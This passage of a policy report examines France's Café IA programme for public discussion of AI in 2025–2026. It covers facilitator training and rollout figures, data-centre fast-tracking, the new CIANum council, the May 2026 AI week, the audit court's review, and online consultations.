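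Two initiatives launched at the summit came closer to what participants had asked for. The first was a coalition on AI's environmental impact, led by France and two UN agencies. The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners, including 37 technology companies. The coalition offers dialogue and joint projects, whereas The Future Society's experts had wanted mandatory standards.

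Hélène Mazzella, who had taken part in the Make.org consultation, told the CESE audience that Europe needed a citizens' convention on AI because nobody had consulted citizens during nearly fifty years of digitisation. Days later, a coalition for public deliberation on AI launched at the summit with the support of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It planned to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries, and Democracy Without Borders says they would reflect their countries' populations by age, gender and education. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* mentions several months of preparation, so Mazzella's speech cannot have prompted the coalition.

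### Data centres and the right to a public debate

The CESE also formally contributed to the summit with an opinion adopted on 14 January 2025 with the help of citizens drawn by lot. *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l'intérêt général* (Meyer and Tordeux Bitker, 2025) calls for environmental and social impact studies before anyone builds a new data centre, and for studies to anticipate local conflicts over resources.

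In his preface to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), dated 6 February, Prime Minister François Bayrou wrote that AI must not be a subject only for specialists' round tables, and that this was the point of the Cafés IA. But in the same plan, the government identified 35 sites for data centres and promised to remove such projects from the remit of the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), the independent authority that organises public debates on major projects. It also intended to remove one level of court proceedings in challenges to data centres, which it expected to save 9 to 18 months.

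Together, these proposals would let residents discuss AI in general at Café IA events but remove the formal debate about a data centre planned for their town. The events could not replace that debate, because a developer has no duty to attend them or answer participants.

Parliament adopted a faster procedure for data centres in April 2026 through the Sénat's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2026), which the Assemblée nationale had passed the day before. Article 15 lets the government class a large data centre as a "project of major national interest". Delfineo's *French simplification law* (2026) explains that this status speeds up changes to planning rules and connection to the electricity grid, and that large sites had been taking five to seven years to complete.

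The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2025), whose representative had spoken at the CESE, had drafted an amendment to delete the article, arguing that it set no limit on the growth of data centres. In February 2026 a Senate committee rejected a separate bill to regulate where companies could build data centres. According to the Sénat (2026), the committee thought existing rules already covered most of the bill's concerns and preferred to complete article 15.

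The fate of the proposal on public debates is less clear. In December 2024 the environment ministry had already drafted a decree to remove all industrial facilities from the CNDP's remit. Les Epl's *Projets industriels vers la suppression de la possibilité d'organiser un débat public* (2024) explains that developers could still choose to hold a consultation with a CNDP-appointed guarantor under the draft, but the CNDP could no longer require one. The exclusion was apparently not in force on 12 January 2026, when the CNDP ordered a consultation on an industrial heating project near Paris (CNDP, *Communiqué de décisions*, 2026).

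The government meanwhile pursued another decree to exclude underground power lines. The CNDP complained in its *Avis de la Commission nationale du débat public* (2025) that nobody had told it about the plan. The Ministère de la Transition écologique (2025) summarised the change that December without listing data centres among the exclusions. It is unclear whether the government ever kept its promise to remove them.

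## Café IA at national scale, 2025–2026

On 6 February 2025, the day before the citizens' morning at the CESE, the government set a target for Café IA. The plan from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle aimed to "sensibiliser" (raise awareness among) two million people by the end of 2027, relying particularly on digital advisers. It lists secondary pupils, students, employees, people returning to work and the general public, but does not specify what each of them has to attend or how they will be counted.

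If all two million people have to attend a session within 35 months, about 57,000 must attend each month on average. With the facilitation kit's groups of 4 to 10, that requires between 5,700 and 14,300 sessions a month.

A looser definition would make the target of two million much easier to reach. Under the same plan, France's more than five million secondary pupils were to be offered an online micro-course on AI from September 2025. If ministers counted every pupil who took it, they could reach the target without holding any cafés. This is not proposed in the plan, but without a counting method it would be hard to object to.

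### A new council and a separate mission

In June 2025 the government announced that it would replace the CNNum with the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum, the AI and Digital Council). A decree followed on 4 September, and the members took office four days later. The co-chairs are Anne Bouverot, who had led the AI Commission on which Babinet sat, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency. Babinet left the council's leadership and took charge of extending Café IA nationwide. The Mission Café IA now runs the programme.

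The CIANum describes its status in *The AI and Digital Council*. It has two co-chairs and fifteen members: eight experts, four parliamentarians, and one representative each from the CESE, the Conseil d'analyse économique and the national digital ethics committee. They are unpaid, serve two years and must meet at least three times a year. Like its predecessor, the council can only advise. The government may consult it on any draft digital law, and a majority of its members can also take up a subject on their own initiative.

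The council's permanent staff work from the Directorate General for Enterprises, the economy ministry department that encourages companies to adopt AI. This places the staff closer to business than to the people who attend the cafés, though it doesn't make the council's opinions any less independent.

For those people, the split between council and mission matters more. The CNNum both organised the discussions and advised ministers, so it could at least pass on what it had heard. The CIANum's list of duties includes contributing to public debate but does not mention Café IA. There is a good case for the split, since a team that only runs cafés can concentrate on running many of them. But it also means that participants' opinions have to pass through one more institution to reach a minister.

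By February 2026 the Mission had launched an interactive map of facilitators and events, and in May it helped organise a national AI week.

### How the rollout works

The programme depends on facilitators employed by other organisations. According to a deputy's written question in the Assemblée nationale, associations and local authorities had hired about 4,000 digital advisers since 2021, and the state paid €50,000 per post for 24 months. That comes to about €200 million, twenty times the sum Macron promised for Café IA. The cafés are cheap largely because another budget covers most of the cost of the facilitators.

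An adviser who wants to run a café first takes a course called *Animer un Café IA* ("Running a Café IA"). The course has been available since March 2025, lasts 17 hours and is taught in person, online or both, according to Conseiller numérique, the newsletter for members of the ANCT's adviser scheme. The state pays for it, and it counts towards the advisers' compulsory training. La Mednum, the cooperative of digital inclusion organisations, publishes the course dates.

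The adviser can then register as a facilitator and appear on the Mission's map, where a library or employer that wants to host a café can find someone nearby. The Mission offers teaching materials for the sessions, which it produced with partners including Inria, LaborIA, the media regulator Arcom and the environment agency Ademe. The ANCT also paid for 1,000 printed copies of the facilitation kit, according to Conseiller numérique (2026).

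In early 2026 the scheme added a second course, on helping the public use AI. Advisers try out tools that generate text, images, video and presentations, then practise helping someone else use them. The scheme had already planned nearly 25 sessions for the first half of the year. The new course is a sensible addition, because a resident who asks about a chatbot probably wants an answer more than a debate. But it moves the advisers' work on AI away from discussion and towards adoption.

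According to the deputy's question, the adviser scheme is due to stop in 2027, the same year as the two million target, and contracts will run out in waves before then. The deputy also puts the number of people in France who still struggle with digital technology at 13 million. Advisers were already supposed to help them with tax returns and benefit claims before being asked to hold cafés as well.

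### What the figures count

The first substantial results came from a workshop at Numérique en Commun[s], a conference for digital inclusion workers, which Conseiller numérique (2025) had announced for 29 and 30 October. In nine months, 760 advisers had trained and 220 people had registered as facilitators. Advisers had filed 55,000 activity reports on AI, 2.4% of all the support they recorded.

The total number of these reports includes many activities that are not cafés and misses many cafés, so it does not measure café attendance. An adviser who spends twenty minutes showing a pensioner how to use ChatGPT may file a report on AI. A teacher who runs a café for ten colleagues does not file one, because teachers are not part of the scheme.

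By February 2026 the numbers had grown. La Ressourcerie's *Newsletter Ressourcerie #17* (2026), another mailing for the advisers, reports that more than 1,000 of them had taken the café course and that they had held nearly 90,000 support sessions on AI within a year. If the sessions and the activity reports count the same thing, the monthly average rose from about 6,100 to 7,500. As a measure of Café IA, the new figure has the same flaw as the earlier one.

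The training figures are more useful, because they show how hard each facilitator would have to work to meet the target through small groups alone:

| Facilitators | Monthly sessions each, groups of 10 | Monthly sessions each, groups of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (every adviser recruited) | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 (advisers trained by February 2026) | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| 220 (facilitators registered by October 2025) | 26 | 65 |

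If all 4,000 advisers took part, the target would be demanding but possible. The 1,000 who had trained would each have to run at least one full café a week for almost three years, on top of their ordinary appointments. The 220 could not meet the target. Schools, associations and companies also run cafés, so the advisers do not have to meet it alone, but the government chose them as its main resource and only about a quarter had taken the course.

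### The AI week of May 2026

The largest count of actual participants comes from the *Semaine de l'IA pour tous* ("AI week for all"), which ran from 18 to 24 May 2026. La Mednum and the Make.org Foundation organised it with the Mission. According to the organisers' own figures in the week's publication, *L'IA au quotidien* (2026), nearly 60,000 people took part in more than 1,200 events. The targets were 50,000 people and 1,500 events.

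Sixty thousand people is a good result for one week, but it is about 3% of the national target of two million. The organisers would need to repeat it every month for nearly three years to reach that target. At a steady pace, the programme should have reached more than 900,000 people by the end of that May. The published figures don't suggest that it came close, although unreported cafés could narrow the gap.

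The average event had about 50 participants, too many for everyone to speak in an hour. Many events were not cafés. DRANE PACA (2026), the education ministry's digital office for the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region, invited schools to organise workshops, guest speakers and exhibitions as well as Cafés IA. Its programme included a day of "vibe coding", in which people make software by describing what they want to an AI.

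Even events called "Café IA" may not include much discussion. OpenAgenda's *Semaine de l'IA pour tous* advertised one near Lille as a clear and accessible presentation that would define AI, explain its main principles and show examples of current tools. This sounds more like a class than the circle of chairs and sticky notes that Dujardin recommends, though the audience may have talked for an hour afterwards.

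To learn from participants, La Mednum sent a questionnaire to more than 1,600 people, and almost 350 replied that they used AI every day. It then invited some of these daily users to focus groups with the Maison de l'IA, a public education centre. The organisers had expected to hear mostly about work, writing and saving time, but people also talked about a dying garden plant, kitchen improvements for €700, and a holiday in Romania with walks short enough for the family. They said AI had also become a topic of conversation at family meals and among friends.

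This is pleasant and probably accurate, and it corrects the idea that AI matters only through productivity. But La Mednum recruited only people who already used AI daily, which left out those who avoid it or lost work because of it. It also asked participants how they used AI and how they imagined that changing in five years, so a translator who wanted publishers to stop using machine translation would have had little to contribute.

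### Doubts about the facilitators

Facilitators can be wrong, because seventeen hours of training is enough to learn how to run a discussion but not to learn the technology, law and economics well enough to correct everything that ten people might say. The ANCT also set a loose condition for registration, opening it to trained advisers and to anyone else with "the necessary skills" to lead group discussions on AI.

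The programme responds that facilitators are there to help others talk, and La Ressourcerie describes the course as training for that role. This makes sense for a discussion about homework, where the participants know their own situation best. It works less well when the facilitator gives a presentation on how AI works, as at the event near Lille, because the audience came for facts and there may be nobody in the room who can correct a mistake.

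Facilitators can also be partial. The state trains them and helps to pay for them, and it has said that it wants people to adopt AI. But the material they receive also covers AI's risks and harms. The February 2026 mailing recommended an interview with the researcher Clément Marquet on the social and ecological conflicts around AI infrastructure, the cybersecurity agency's study of threats from generative AI, and a game about bias and environmental impact. It also announced a talk on cultural and linguistic bias by the team behind Compar:IA, a public tool for comparing chatbots in French.

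Like Dujardin's guide and Roussel's advice, the list leaves out loss of control over AI. The government's plan of February 2025 assigned "systemic risks" to the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'IA (INESIA), a new state institute that evaluates AI models. It makes sense for specialists to test models, but how much risk to accept is not a technical question, which is a reason to include the public in discussing it.

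Responsibilities are also unclear. A town hall may employ the facilitator, the state helps to pay the salary, La Mednum publishes the course dates, the ANCT supplies the kit and the Mission puts the facilitator on its map. If a resident complains that a café was misleading, any of the five could reasonably say that another was responsible. Similarly, an adviser who hears a good idea or a serious complaint about the benefits office has several organisations to tell, but none is clearly responsible for acting on it.

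### The Cour des comptes

In November 2025 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, reviewed the state's AI policy in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). It found that local areas and the wider public had not so far been a priority. The state had not used the strategy to plan how to talk to the public about AI's economic and social effects. Its leaders had spoken more about French research and start-ups than about the upheaval to come, and the publicity around the Paris summit was intense but brief. The court thought it was becoming more necessary to talk to the public as AI's effects spread faster.

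This judgement concerns the whole strategy and doesn't test whether Café IA works, but the budgets support it. The court describes the state's help for businesses that want to adopt AI as very modest. Its main example is IA Booster, a €10 million programme for small and medium-sized firms. IA Booster's webinars and online courses reached just over 20,000 people, and it also paid part of the cost of individual advice for several hundred firms. Macron had promised the same amount for Café IA, which is supposed to reach a hundred times as many people.

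The government's later promises still favoured the workplace. In July 2025 it announced *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), a plan to train 15 million professionals by 2030 and recruit 300 "AI ambassadors" to encourage companies to use AI.

In the organisers' defence, the advisers' training had started only eight months before the court published its findings. The AI week, which was held after that, was the kind of event for a wide public that the court had found lacking, though like the summit it lasted only a few days.

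The court also complained that the state had launched the third phase of its strategy without properly evaluating the first two, and it asked for performance indicators. Café IA would benefit from indicators too. Organisers could count attendees, ask them a few questions before and after, and check a year later whether any host had changed a decision because of what people said. This would cost little and show far more than a count of activity reports.

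The court wanted to place the CIANum beside a new AI secretariat under the prime minister and divide it into four groups. Civil society would sit with companies and public administrations in a group of "users", which would advise on which tasks to automate first and what was holding back the spread of AI. A person who objects to automation would fit badly there. Trade unions and sociologists would join a different group, which would anticipate social change and steer technology towards the common good. That group seems a much better place for the public too.

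### Two online consultations

The public has had other chances to give an opinion. The Dialogue national IA, an online consultation, had 33,922 participants, nearly three times as many as Make.org's consultation before the summit. The CIANum also held a consultation from 10 December 2025 to 12 January 2026 to help plan its work, and 6,122 people replied.

The smaller consultation is more instructive because the council was frank about who had answered. The French AI and Digital Council's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* acknowledges a "community bias". Managers and senior professionals made up 45% of respondents, while manual workers made up 0.4% and agricultural workers 0.25%, or about 24 and 15 people nationwide. An online consultation can attract five times as many people and still miss these groups.

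The results need to be read with that in mind. Three quarters of respondents saw digital technology as a potential threat to democracy, and 61% considered technological dependence a critical threat. The most popular priority was the reliability of information, at 64%. Strict oversight of personal AI use was favoured by 58%, a finding the council reports alongside respondents' worries about the environment. Warehouse workers might have put surveillance or pay first, but too few of them responded to tell.

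The council says it has adopted the respondents' priorities and is using them to steer its projects. This is more than most café participants can expect, but the commitment is still fairly weak, because the priorities bind only the council and are broad enough to cover almost anything it might have done anyway. In its statement of intent for 2025–2027, the CIANum also promises to work openly and collectively, pay particular attention to protecting children online, and study digital inclusion as AI tools develop.

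Many respondents asked for citizens' assemblies. The council has not promised one, but it accepts that future discussions cannot be only online, because digital exclusion affects 31.5% of the population, and it has committed to reaching people in other ways. The digital advisers already meet many digitally excluded people every week. If each café discussed one common question and the adviser sent the answers to the CIANum, the council could hear from some of the people its online form missed.
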